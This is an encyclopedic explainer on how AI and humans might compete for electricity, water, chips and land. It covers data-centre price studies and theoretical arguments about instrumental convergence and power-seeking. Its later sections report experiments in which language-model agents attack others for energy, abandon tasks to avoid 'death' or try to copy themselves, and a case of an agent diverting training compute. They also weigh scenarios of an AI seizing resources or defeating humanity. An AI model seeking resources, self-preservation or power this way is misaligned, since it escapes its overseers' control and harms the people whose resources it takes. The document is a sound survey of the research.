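# Resource competition and conflict between AI and humans

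## What does it mean for AI and humans to compete for resources?

Artificial intelligence (AI) needs chips, electricity to run them, water or air to cool them, and land for the buildings that house them. People also need electricity, water, land and electronics. Researchers who study resource competition between AI and humans ask when these needs conflict, who becomes poorer as a result, and whether the conflict could become violent. The subject ranges from effects on electricity bills, which economists can already measure, to possible wars with machines far more capable than people, which researchers can only argue about.

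Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human or human organisation at almost every task. Either could be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers or users did not want. This can happen without malice. For example, an AI that runs a water company's pumps would be misaligned if it emptied the reservoir to meet this month's delivery target when the company also wanted water next month.

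Parties compete for a resource when it is scarce and what one uses is no longer available to another, whether or not anyone fights. Conflict is action by one party to stop another from getting what it wants, including through coercion, dispossession, or violence. War is large-scale, sustained, violent conflict. Two bidders at an auction are competing. If one locks the other out of the room, they are in conflict but not at war.

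*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines conflict differently, as any outcome that falls short of the Pareto frontier when the parties' aims partly overlap. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes in which nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. This definition includes lawsuits and wars, and also two fishing fleets that exhaust a fishery without acting against each other. It excludes a theft that wastes nothing, because once the thief has the wallet, no change would help either person without hurting the other. That exclusion matters for AI because a superintelligence might take what people own quickly and with very little waste. Defining conflict as action against another party includes such a seizure, so that definition is better for asking what people could lose.

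### Why electricity is scarce and a published theorem is not

Economists call electricity a rival good because a kilowatt-hour that powers a server cannot also heat a kitchen. A theorem is non-rival, because a million people can use it at once without using it up. This is true even of a secret theorem, though its owner can withhold it from others.

A trained AI model is a file that anyone who has the software can easily duplicate, as Hammond and colleagues point out, but each running copy uses chips and power. So AI could make people much richer in things that can be copied, such as proofs, designs and software, while raising the price of things that only one user can have at a time.

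The supply of a rival resource can still grow. People can build more power stations, for example, and over a decade or two they usually do. Competition is most intense where demand grows faster than supply, as it does now on electricity grids.

### Three routes by which AI could cost people resources

The first kind of competition is between people who own AI and other people. The owners want electricity and chips for their AI, others want them for something else, and the owners pay more or buy them first. The AI is one use of the electricity, as an aluminium smelter might be, and not a competitor itself.

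On the second route, the AI is a buyer. Suppose AI systems control money, spend it on energy, land or computing power for their own ends, and earn far more from a kilowatt-hour than a household can afford to pay for it. Even if every purchase is legal and every seller is willing, a person whose wages have fallen may be unable to afford heating, housing and food. The competition is between AIs and the people who bid against them, but people who own land or power stations also have a stake because they profit from selling.

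This differs from the first route in whose goals the spending serves. Groups of AI agents already trade million-dollar assets, according to Hammond and colleagues, but they trade on behalf of human principals, meaning the people or firms they act for. If the principal sets the goal and keeps the profit, anyone bidding against the agent is still competing with a person or firm that has a very good tool.

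In the third route, an AI takes or destroys what people need without going through a market. It might seize a power station by force, or it might build over farmland or pollute a river while doing something else, without regard for the people nearby. The parties are the AI and whoever depended on the resource. Harm as a side effect isn't yet conflict, because neither side has tried to stop the other. It becomes conflict when people try to stop the construction and the AI blocks their efforts. The second and third routes both assume that some AI wants resources for itself, and why it would is a separate question.

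### Data centres and the price of electricity

The first route is open today and can be seen in data centres, the buildings full of servers on which AI models train and run.

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. In November 2026, the agency's World Energy Outlook projected that they would use about 1,000 TWh in 2030 (Kitson, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, 2026). The projection assumes governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026), and slightly exceeds the agency's earlier projection of 950 TWh.

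Data centres used only about 1.7% of the world's electricity in 2025. Total consumption that year was 28,600 TWh, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. Data centres made up a larger share of the growth. Their use rose 17% while total use rose 3%, so they accounted for roughly 70 TWh of the extra 830, or about one-twelfth.

Data centres strain power grids because their demand is concentrated and grows quickly. The IEA estimates that by 2027 a single server rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. Companies can also build a data centre faster than utilities can build lines to it. Far more capacity has been proposed than built. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, counted 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts. In Britain alone, 140 proposed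 schemes could together need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's present peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. The IEA does not expect developers to build all of these.

A large new electricity customer can raise or lower everyone else's bills, depending on how much it adds to the utility's costs. Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year and sells a billion kilowatt-hours, so it has to charge 10 cents for each. A data centre then buys another 250 million. If serving it adds $10 million to the utility's costs, the average price falls to 8.8 cents and the older customers gain. If serving it adds $40 million, because the utility needs a new line and a new gas plant, the average price rises to 11.2 cents. The break-even point is $25 million. A regulator can also make the data centre pay the whole $40 million, so that the older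 customers still pay 10 cents.

So the effect could go either way, and American researchers have found it going both ways.

The most recent large study links 385 data centres to the prices charged by 42 US utilities between 2020 and 2025. Vishrut Rana, Christian Kaps and Serguei Netessine, of Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania, estimated what prices would have been without the new data centres. *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that, by their estimate, the data centres added $1.70 per megawatt-hour for households and $5.40 for industrial customers, or about 4% of the rise in household prices over the period and 15% of the rise in industrial prices. A household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay $1.70 more each month because of data centres, out of a total increase of about $42.

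In a second working paper, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) estimated that data centres raised household electricity prices by 2.1% between 2010 and 2024, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026). That figure is a share of the price itself, while the 4% from Harvard and Pennsylvania is a share of the price increase, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. At the July 2026 average of 18.31 cents per kilowatt-hour, 2.1% comes to nearly 0.4 cents, or a little under $4 a month for the same household. MIT's estimate is therefore about twice the other one, over a longer period.

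Both averages combine effects that differ by type of owner. The MIT researchers found a 5.6% effect at investor-owned utilities and none at cooperatives. Rana, Kaps and Netessine found an increase from colocation centres, whose owners rent space to other businesses, but no discernible increase from data centres belonging to the largest technology companies.

The effect on wholesale prices, which utilities and other bulk buyers pay to generators, has been larger. In *Processing Power*, a working paper of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026) simulated 23 regional US markets hour by hour and plant by plant. They estimated that data centres had raised wholesale prices by 6.9% nationally and 15% in northern Virginia by 2025, and that the national effect would reach 12.3% by 2028 in their preferred scenario. The effect on bills can be much smaller, because wholesale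 energy is only part of what a household pays for. If it made up 40% of the bill and the utility passed on the full increase, a 6.9% rise in wholesale prices would raise the bill by about 2.8%. This is close to the 2.7% that MIT found across all retail customers, though the 40% is an illustrative round number and the match is partly luck.

Kay and colleagues also found that about half of the increase in payments to generators is a windfall, transferred from one group of people to another. In a wholesale market, the most expensive plant that the grid needs in a given hour sets the price for every plant running. When data centres push demand up to a costlier plant, the owners of all the cheaper plants also collect the higher price, for power they would have sold anyway.

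Other researchers dispute that data centres have raised household electricity prices. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill* (2026), from the Electric Power Research Institute, found that data centres modestly lowered average retail rates between 2015 and 2024. That estimate corrects for the fact that companies may choose to build where power is already cheap, which would make data centres look harmless in a simple comparison. The New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026), at Rutgers University, found no statistically significant effect on household bills at the level of the utility, where regulators set rates. This result is weak evidence, because its two estimates, plus $0.35 a month and minus $2.00 a month, differ by more than the $1.70 effect in the Harvard and Pennsylvania study.

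The consulting firm E3 reviewed eleven such studies. Its *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) reports that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found no general link between growing demand and higher rates, except in PJM, the grid region that includes Virginia, Pennsylvania and Ohio. It also cites a Georgia Tech paper that found a small average increase in some US counties after a first data centre arrived. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, paid for E3's review, though E3 wrote it independently. Netessine was an Amazon Scholar until April 2026, and the Harvard and Pennsylvania team took no research money from the companies involved.

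NRDC's *AI Should Pull Its Own (Electric) Weight* takes the opposing view that data centres are raising wholesale prices across the board, which fits the Dallas results. CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026) describes a study that found poorer rural households carry a disproportionate share of the cost. This finding does not contradict the national estimates, because the average effect can be small even when bills are painful in particular places.

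Together, the studies suggest that data centres have so far accounted for a small part of the rise in American household electricity bills, and for a larger part of the increases in PJM and among industrial customers. Other factors have contributed more. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* lists the replacement and strengthening of old grids, storms and wildfires, and swings in natural gas prices alongside growing demand.

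The past may be a poor guide here, because EPRI's and MIT's data both stop in 2024, when many grids still had spare capacity. *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate* (Storrow, 2026) suggests that construction may have begun to outrun some regional grids in 2025. Lawrence Berkeley projects that data centres will use 11.8% of US electricity by 2030, according to EconoTimes. Once spare capacity is gone, each new data centre resembles the $40 million customer more than the $10 million one.

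### Water, land, chips and local opposition

There is less evidence on other resources. Water that evaporates from a data centre's cooling tower is no longer available to farms and households downstream, so in a dry district the data centre competes for water as directly as it does for power. Press coverage such as *Data Centers May Have A Frustrating Effect On Your Power Bills* (Ariedo, 2026) lists water alongside electricity as something data centres use in large quantities, but gives no figures. Even a national total would be of little use, because water saved in a wet region doesn't help a dry one.

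Most complaints about data centres' use of land concern their effects on people nearby. Residents object to noise, generator exhaust and damage to residential streets and open country, according to a Washington Post article quoted in Slashdot's *Do Data Centers Have a Smaller Effect on Electricity Prices* (2026). Some developers who are tired of waiting for a grid connection now plan to build gas plants on their own sites, which would take more land and produce more exhaust. The IEA tracked these projects in the United States by satellite and found that work had begun on about one-fifth of them.

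Among chips, the shortage is in high-bandwidth memory, the fast, stacked kind that AI chips need. It developed in late 2025 and early 2026, and the IEA expects it to last until at least the end of 2027. Memory makers can shift factory capacity towards the product that pays best, so someone buying an ordinary laptop may be bidding against an AI company without knowing it. The IEA doesn't estimate the effect on prices, so it is still unclear how much of any rise in memory prices is due to AI, whereas AI's effect on electricity prices is now better understood. Gas turbines are also in short supply, after orders jumped 70% in 2025.

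Public opinion has moved faster than any of these prices. In a Heatmap Pro poll in the summer of 2025, 28% of respondents blamed data centres for higher electricity prices. By early summer 2026, 53% did. NCEA, a think tank that considers the blame misplaced, reports both figures in its brief *Rising Electricity Rates*. An unsigned explainer from Addicting Info, *Data centers and your electricity bill*, counted eight US states with disputes over data centres on local ballots in October 2026. Ryan Hledik of the Brattle Group, a consultancy, thinks the opposition now includes other grievances, such as fear for jobs. "All of that is getting packaged together", he told the Post, as quoted by Slashdot.

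More than 300 organisations have joined a White House pledge to protect ratepayers, and Anthropic, an AI developer, says it will cover any increase in consumer prices that its data centres cause, according to EconoTimes. Ari Peskoe, who directs the Electricity Law Initiative at Harvard Law School, is unpersuaded by the pledge. He says serving large facilities can still require new generating equipment, which somebody has to pay for, according to the Salata Institute's *The data center boom is colliding with the grid’s hardest problems* (2026).

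Everyone in these disputes is a person or an organisation of people. Households and manufacturers pay, generators and shareholders collect the money, regulators divide the costs, and voters can remove the officials who oversee the regulators. The AI has no stake in the outcome. If the owners used the same servers to stream films instead, the neighbours would have the same quarrel with the same companies. The price studies do not isolate AI, since they cover data centres of every kind, and MIT's data begin in 2010, more than a decade before the release of ChatGPT.

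Better-aligned AI would not end such disputes either. Hammond and colleagues observe that aligning each AI with its principal is not enough to prevent conflict if the principals' interests diverge. For example, if one perfectly obedient system bought power for a data centre and another bought it for a steelworks, they would bid against each other as hard as their owners wished.

### Distinct from human conflict, or an extension of it?

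People who discuss war between humans and AI often disagree about whether it would be a new kind of risk or the latest form of an old one. The disagreement is hard to settle because "new" can refer to the causes of the conflict, the parties involved, or its worst possible outcome.

People fight over scarce things, out of fear of a rival who is growing stronger, and because neither side trusts the other's promises. A war with AI that started for these reasons would have the same causes as human conflict. The cause would arguably be distinct if the war started because training had given an AI a goal that no person ever held or wanted.

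Every war so far has had people on both sides, who need food and worry about their children. On the first route to losing resources, this stays true however much AI each side uses. On the second and third routes, one side is an AI acting for itself.

At worst, a war lost to a superintelligence might leave no survivors, or leave survivors who never again have a say in what happens to them. Human wars have killed tens of millions, but people survived all of them and governed whatever was left.

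A person can consistently accept one of these differences and deny another. A historian might think that a war with AI would begin as wars between states do, over mistrust and a shifting balance of power, but could end in extinction, as no war between states has. Someone who expects AI to remain a weapon controlled by humans will deny that the parties are new, but may still fear that the weapon makes the worst case much worse. A third person might agree that an AI would be a wholly new kind of opponent, but expect it to make a deal because it would still need people to run the power stations.

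Each sense calls for different evidence. The historical record of war provides a base rate, a starting estimate based on how often something has happened before, but it is a much weaker guide if the causes of conflict with AI are different. Whether the parties are new matters because people designed courts, treaties and threats of retaliation for use on other people, and these might not work on an AI. How bad the worst outcome could be determines how much effort prevention deserves, even for someone who thinks conflict is unlikely.

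## Why might an AI want resources that people hold?

For almost two decades, some researchers have argued that a capable AI would want resources such as land and electricity because they would help with whatever else it was trying to do. On this view, the AI would want them even though it did not evolve drives like hunger and its developer only trained it to play chess or book flights. Getting resources would be an instrumental goal, which is something an agent wants because it helps with other goals, as money does for most people. A final goal is something the agent wants for its own sake.

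### From winning at chess to wanting more computers

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, improve themselves and acquire resources, "unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a robot that takes whatever actions it expects to win it the most chess games. It can't win while switched off, so it tries to stay on. More processors would let it search more moves, and processors take matter to build and energy to run. Nothing in its goal counts against using other people's machines, so it tries to break into them. Omohundro concludes that more space, time, matter and usable energy would help with almost any goal, and that the AI has no particular reason to care whom it hurts in getting them.

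*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) splits the argument into two claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence could care about nothing except calculating digits of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will still want some of the same means. If both are true, people could predict that an AI will want energy without knowing its final goal.

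Bostrom argues that a machine might keep acquiring resources after it had enough to run on, even if it had nobody to impress, which is often why rich people keep accumulating wealth. More computing power would let it think faster and for longer, and more matter would let it build backups and defences. Even a superintelligence that cared only about one small volume of space could use resources from elsewhere to work out how best to arrange that volume and to guard it. Bostrom adds that an agent may not find gathering resources worth the effort if it has no easy way to do so or faces rivals of similar strength. The argument is strongest for a superintelligence without serious rivals, and much weaker for a system that has to pay market prices and obey the courts.

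An AI could want resources that people hold without disliking people, or even wanting anything they would object to. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines one agent who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Red cubes would satisfy both. Suppose there are 100 objects, and painting an object takes one unit of energy and reshaping it takes another. With 200 units, both agents get everything they want. With 120, either agent could change all 100 objects to suit itself, but that would leave only enough energy to change 20 for the other. Each agent then gains by getting energy that the other would have used.

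### A model of an agent and its regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the argument into mathematics. Their universe consists of n regions, each of which is in some state at each moment. A single agent chooses an action in every region, and that action, together with the region's current state, determines its next state. The agent also has a pool of resources, which it divides among the regions. Some actions are possible only where it has put enough resources, and actions can use resources up or produce more of them. After a finite number of steps the agent halts and scores the final state of the universe:

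U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here s₁ is the final state of the first region, and U₁ is how much the agent values that state. The agent follows whichever possible strategy gives the highest total value.

The model assumes that the agent can find the best strategy, however complicated, and that it stands outside the universe, so its own hardware isn't in any region. What happens in one region affects the others only by changing the agent's pool of resources. People take no actions of their own and appear only as part of the region they live in. The agent is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there changes the agent's score.

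The theorems concern what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch", a series of actions in one region that gives back everything the agent put in and, at some point, yields something extra. Solar panels are an example because they take energy to make but later produce more energy than that.

The first theorem is weak. If an agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there doesn't interfere with one of its best strategies, then at least one best strategy extracts resources from that region. The agent loses nothing by following that strategy, but it might follow another that leaves the region alone. The second theorem shows that if resources from the region would let the agent achieve more elsewhere than it could without them, every best strategy extracts some. The third theorem extends this result to an agent that cares about the region, as long as it would lose less there than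 it would gain elsewhere.

For example, suppose an agent makes steel in one region and people farm in another. The agent can score at most 10 points from steel without outside energy, but 15 if it covers the farmland with solar panels. An agent that is indifferent to the farmland will take energy from it. An agent will also do this if the best and worst states of the farmland differ by 3 points in its scoring, because 15 is more than 10 + 3. If they differ by 8 points, the theorem no longer applies, and the agent might leave the farms alone.

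An agent indifferent to a region has no reason to enter it if extracting resources would use up at least as many as it yielded. The region might be barren, or the people in it might be able to make extraction use up more resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think this is unlikely on a planet as rich in energy as Earth. The agent also has no reason to enter if it has no use for more resources, although by the first theorem it might take them anyway if doing so leaves it no worse off. An agent that does care about the region will leave it alone if it prefers the region as it is and would lose more by disturbing the region than it could gain elsewhere.

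A toy version of the model, the Bit Universe, illustrates that caring about a region is not enough by itself. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also spend one unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. The agent gives each region a weight and tries to maximize the final number of 1s, weighted by region.

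In one example, there are two regions of four bits each. People live in the first, which reads 1010, and the second is empty and reads 0000. If the people's region has a weight of 0 and the empty one has a positive weight, the agent burns all four of the people's bits, leaving XXXX, and uses the energy to turn the empty region into 1111.

If the people's region instead has a weight of 3 and the empty one a weight of 2, the agent burns three bits in the empty region. It uses two units of energy to turn the people's 1010 into 1111 and the third to make a single 1 in the empty region, for a score of 14. This time the energy flows towards the people, but they still lose the pattern they had, which may have been the one they wanted.

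Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, accepts the first two theorems as plausible but finds them unsurprising, since an agent that cares nothing for people will not treat them well. The important question is why designers would build an agent that gives people so little weight, and the model cannot be used to answer it because the weights are inputs. Thorstad points out that designers could simply make the weight on the human region large.

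One reply, which the second run of the Bit Universe suggests, is that a large weight helps people only if the agent measures the right thing. An agent that counts 1s will fill people's homes with 1s. Thorstad also proposes having the agent estimate how likely people are to judge each action morally non-catastrophic, and ignore any action whose estimated likelihood falls below a threshold. This would rule out covering the farms if the agent's estimates were good and it acted on them. Neither the theorems nor the objection shows whether developers can train a powerful AI to do both.

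### What the theorem about power proves

A second body of mathematics concerns power, meaning the ability to achieve many different goals. Some researchers expected AI agents to seek power, while others thought this fear came from imagining machines with human instincts. In response to this dispute, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines what agents would do if they had no instincts and simply pursued a goal as well as possible.

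They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning, which trains AI by rewarding it. The agent moves between states, each state pays a fixed reward, and future rewards count for less by a factor γ (gamma) at each step. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing moves that collects the most reward. Turner and colleagues defined the power of a state as the average reward per step that an optimal agent could go on to collect from it, across many possible reward functions:

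Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s. R(s) is the reward for being in s at the start, and the formula subtracts it because the agent had no control over it. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever, so it collects 1/2 per step on average. An agent in a room with two places to rest can pick the better one, and the larger of two random numbers averages 2/3. If it can rest in only one of the places and visit the other only every second step, its power is about 0.61 when γ is 0.5. An agent with more options therefore has more power, even though it doesn't value options for their own sake.

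The main result is that, when one choice leads to a set of options containing a copy of what another choice offers, most reward functions favour the choice with more options. "Most" means that if you shuffle any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way, at least half of the resulting functions favour the larger set. A follow-up by Turner and Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raised the share that favours avoiding shutdown from a half to at least three-quarters in one small example. Similarly, if four different cards are dealt to four places, one of which is shutdown, shutdown gets the highest card in only a quarter of the possible deals. With many more places, shutdown's share can become tiny. The follow-up suggests that perhaps one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

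Turner and colleagues proved a theorem about optimal policies and left its extension to learned policies for later work, so they did not show that trained AI systems will seek power. They conjectured, but did not prove, that optimal agents take resources from others. Thorstad objects that even if an agent tends to keep its options open, it takes a separate argument to show that it would disempower humanity.

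Thorstad also challenges the counting argument by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states. The agent counts sheep in each state and can move freely among them but can't leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the other choices offer, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour going there. A sophisticated agent might see that all the sheep-counting states are alike and treat them as one, but then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do. If agents would instead go to Dreamland, developers could use it as an off switch.

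This objection is strong against using the theorem as a forecast, because developers don't choose reward functions by shuffling. Thorstad imagines someone who could help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the moral values of these four acts would rank something other than helping first, but that doesn't predict what a moderately decent person will do. The theorem still counters the charge of anthropomorphism that prompted it, because it shows that an agent can seek power without any human-like urge to dominate.

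### When a useful thing is not worth pursuing

Being a billionaire would help many people achieve their goals, but few try to become one. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, uses this example to separate two claims that the argument tends to conflate: that resources would be useful to an AI, and that it would be rational for the AI to pursue them. An AI can accept the first claim and still not pursue resources, because doing so takes time, may fail, and rules out other things it could do. If its only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, it would be irrational to stop and build better computers, because that would delay the milk.

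To test the second claim, Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia, with desires drawn at random from all possible desires. If Sia must make a single choice between two acts with different expected consequences, its desires are equally likely to favour either. In other kinds of decision, Gallow finds that Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, or give it more choices later. But Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources, surviving or becoming more intelligent.

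A common reply is that a superintelligence could get resources so easily that it would hardly notice the downsides. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming the downsides are small means assuming something about the agent's desires. That is only partly right, because some downsides are physical, such as the energy used to build solar panels. A better engineer can build panels that generate that much energy in one year instead of ten, which helps any agent that wants energy. The milk example also depends on a short deadline. An AI with the goal of keeping a city supplied with milk for a century would have time to invest in land and cows.

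Thorstad adds that it matters how strongly an agent pursues resources. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if certain to get away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too. To support fears of catastrophe, then, it isn't enough to show that AI agents will want some power. Someone must show that they would want enough of it to disempower humanity permanently, and that no scruple would outweigh this. Thorstad observes that existing AI systems can already reproduce many human moral judgements. The usual reply is that an agent can know what people consider wrong without caring about it, as fraudsters often do. Thorstad accepts the distinction but says that anyone who claims AI agents would lack moral motivation must argue for this rather than assume it.

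Tarsney (2025) defends part of the claim against both critics in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. With a little energy, an agent can raise the chance of any one of them to 50%, leaving the other two at 25% each. With a lot of energy, it can raise any one to 80%, leaving the others at 10% each. Unless the agent values all three outcomes equally, it will prefer to have more energy, whichever outcome it favors.

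Suppose an AI values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0, and expects a score of 0.5 with a little energy and 0.8 with a lot. To get the larger amount, it would accept up to a 37.5% chance of ending with nothing, since 62.5% of 0.8 is 0.5. This is a stronger result than the claim that resources are useful, because it specifies how much risk the AI would take to get them.

Real choices are rarely this simple, as Tarsney acknowledges. Most open some possibilities and close others, so the agent's preference depends on what it wants. Suppose there are ten outcomes, and the agent can have one of two powers. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, which leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it triple the chance of any one outcome relative to each of the others. An agent that only wants to avoid one disaster is certain to avoid it with the first power and has about a 92% chance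 with the second. An agent that wants only one particular outcome has about an 11% chance of getting it with the first power and a 25% chance with the second. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose.

The exception is an agent that could gain nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would want such power whatever their goals, unless they already expected to do very well without it or would have to give up a great deal to get it. Tarsney thinks that in a world with many competing powers, where nobody can hope for so much, instrumental convergence may be of little help in predicting how AI agents will behave. Bostrom similarly restricts his claim to agents without serious rivals.

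Someone can sometimes gain power, in Tarsney's sense, without anyone else losing it. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with whatever the others suggested, each of them has complete power over the toppings. But energy that one party uses is no longer available to the rest. An AI that sought power by making friends or learning facts might take nothing from anyone, but if it collected power stations, it would leave fewer for people.

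### How much is enough?

The critics' objections do not refute the conditional claim that an AI will seek more resources if the improvement in its results would keep outweighing what it takes to get them. Whether it would depends on the AI's goal. An insatiable goal is one that more resources always serve better, so the agent never has enough. A goal such as delivering one quart of milk is satiable, and satisfying it takes few resources.

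Suppose an AI has 50 units of energy and people have another 50. The AI can try to take the people's share. If it succeeds it has 100 units, and if it fails it loses everything. The table compares three goals, each scored from 0 to 1.

| The AI's goal | Score with 50 units | Score with 100 units | Largest risk of failure it would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every unit is worth the same | 0.500 | 1.000 | 50% |
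| Every 10 units halve the distance to a perfect score | 0.969 | 0.999 | about 3% |
| 10 units are enough | 1.000 | 1.000 | none |

The first AI would attack even with a 40% chance of losing everything. The second already has nearly all it could want, so a 10% chance of failure would deter it. But its goal can never be fully satisfied, because its score never quite reaches 1, and it would attack too if the risk fell to 1%. Diminishing returns therefore protect people only as long as taking their resources would be dangerous or use up a lot of the AI's own.

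Even a goal with an obvious end can have this problem. Bostrom considers an AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it might slightly doubt its count and use more resources to check it again and again. If it were 99.9999% sure and another round of checks would make it 99.99999% sure, it would accept at most about a one-in-a-million risk to do them. If checking had no risk or other downside, it would keep going. A modest downside would be very effective at deterring an AI like this, but much less effective at deterring the first AI in the table.

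Designers could try to build agents that seek fewer resources. Thorstad suggests capping the agent's score or making the agent averse to risk. Another option is an agent that accepts any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares trace this idea to Herbert Simon in 1956, but they doubt that it would be safe by itself, because building a second, more ambitious AI to do the job might also count as good enough.

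### AI systems that don't maximise anything

All of these calculations assume that the AI consistently picks whatever scores highest. No physical system can do this perfectly, because the computation would be too large, and Grace argues that useful AI might not even come close. A robot could reliably tidy a house by following a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north", but it wouldn't tend to look for new ways to keep the house tidy, such as buying the house next door to store the clutter. Grace compares this with a range of thermostats, from the simplest, which switches the heating on and off, to the most extreme, which builds a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees.

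Companies might prefer to keep their AIs simple. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the firm's success in unforeseen ways, and an AI that caused expensive surprises would be a poor product. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents* similarly suggests that horses are probably worth more to their owners because they pursue goals without zeal. It also notes that the argument for catastrophe seems to apply to corporations, which seek money and influence on a large scale, so anyone who accepts the argument should explain why corporations haven't already destroyed humanity.

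There is also pressure in the other direction, because a firm that wants an AI to plan as well as act, for months without supervision, wants something closer to the mining empire. Grace expects the market to push AI further in this direction than is good for society, though not necessarily to an extreme, because some of the harm would fall on people other than the buyer. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that even an imperfect maximiser would probably strip a region if it were powerful enough and could work out how. Their argument applies only to systems that are already looking for such opportunities.

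### How language models behave when resources run short

Experiments with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can test some of this, though only in small artificial worlds. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) describes a simulation in which agents used up energy and died when it ran out. The agents could gather energy, share it, reproduce or attack one another, and they were not programmed to value survival. When energy was plentiful, they shared it and reproduced. Under extreme scarcity, some killed others for their energy, and the attack rate exceeded 80% in the strongest models.

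In a second test, Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch treasure that lay beyond a lethal poison zone. Compliance fell from 100% without the poison to 33% with it. This fits Omohundro's argument less well than it may seem to. The chess robot protects itself to win more games. An agent that reasoned the same way would give up its task to stay alive only if it expected to die before finishing. The models may instead have been imitating the many people and characters in their training data who try not to die. That would still be a reason to seek resources, but a developer might have to remove it differently.

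Models can also exhaust a shared resource without wanting more than their share. In GovSim, a simulation from Piatti and colleagues' *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), five agents fish the same lake. The stock doubles each month, up to a limit of 100 tons, so the group can take 50 tons a month from a full lake indefinitely, or 10 tons each. Even the best model kept the resource going in fewer than 54% of runs. *Cooperate or Collapse* attributes most failures to the models' inability to work out how their own catches would affect the group in the long term. Agents sustained the resource significantly better when prompted to consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did. Models much stronger than these 2024 ones might avoid errors of arithmetic and foresight, but that alone would not make them willing to share.

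He and colleagues (2025) tested more directly for instrumental goals in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*. They built a set of tests to compare models trained mainly to get results with models trained on people's ratings of their answers, expecting the first kind to be more prone to unintended strategies. In some early cases, a model told to make money tried to copy itself, though nobody had asked it to. This is close to what Omohundro predicted, but such a step takes little effort in a test scenario, and a model can take it without having any lasting goal of acquiring resources.

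Outside such tests, the developers of ROME, an AI agent from Alibaba, reported that it had diverted computing power during training to a purpose they had not set.

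## Is there enough for both?

An AI that wanted more energy and materials might not need to take them from people. Sunlight falls on empty deserts, nobody lives on the asteroids, and almost all of the Sun's light misses the planets. Some people conclude that even an AI with no concern for humans would leave humans alone, because it could get more resources elsewhere. Whether they are right depends on how much energy the AI wants, how quickly its demand grows, and how hard the other sources are to reach.

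### How many doublings are left?

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) cites a figure of about 180,000 terawatt-hours for people's total energy use in 2022, including fuel for cars, furnaces and boilers. That is an average of about 20 terawatts, about 370 times as much as data centres use.

If data centres' use keeps doubling, it will pass much larger amounts sooner than most people would guess:

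| Data centres would use as much as | Average power | Doublings from 2025 | Years, at one doubling every five years | Years, at one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People use today for everything | 20 terawatts | 8.5 | 43 | 9 |
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 174,000 terawatts | 21.6 | 108 | 22 |
| The Sun's whole output | 383 trillion terawatts | 52.6 | 263 | 53 |

Both growth rates are assumptions rather than forecasts. Doubling every five years roughly continues the IEA's projection for 2025 to 2030. Doubling every year is an extreme case that would probably require AI-run factories and robots to build the power stations.

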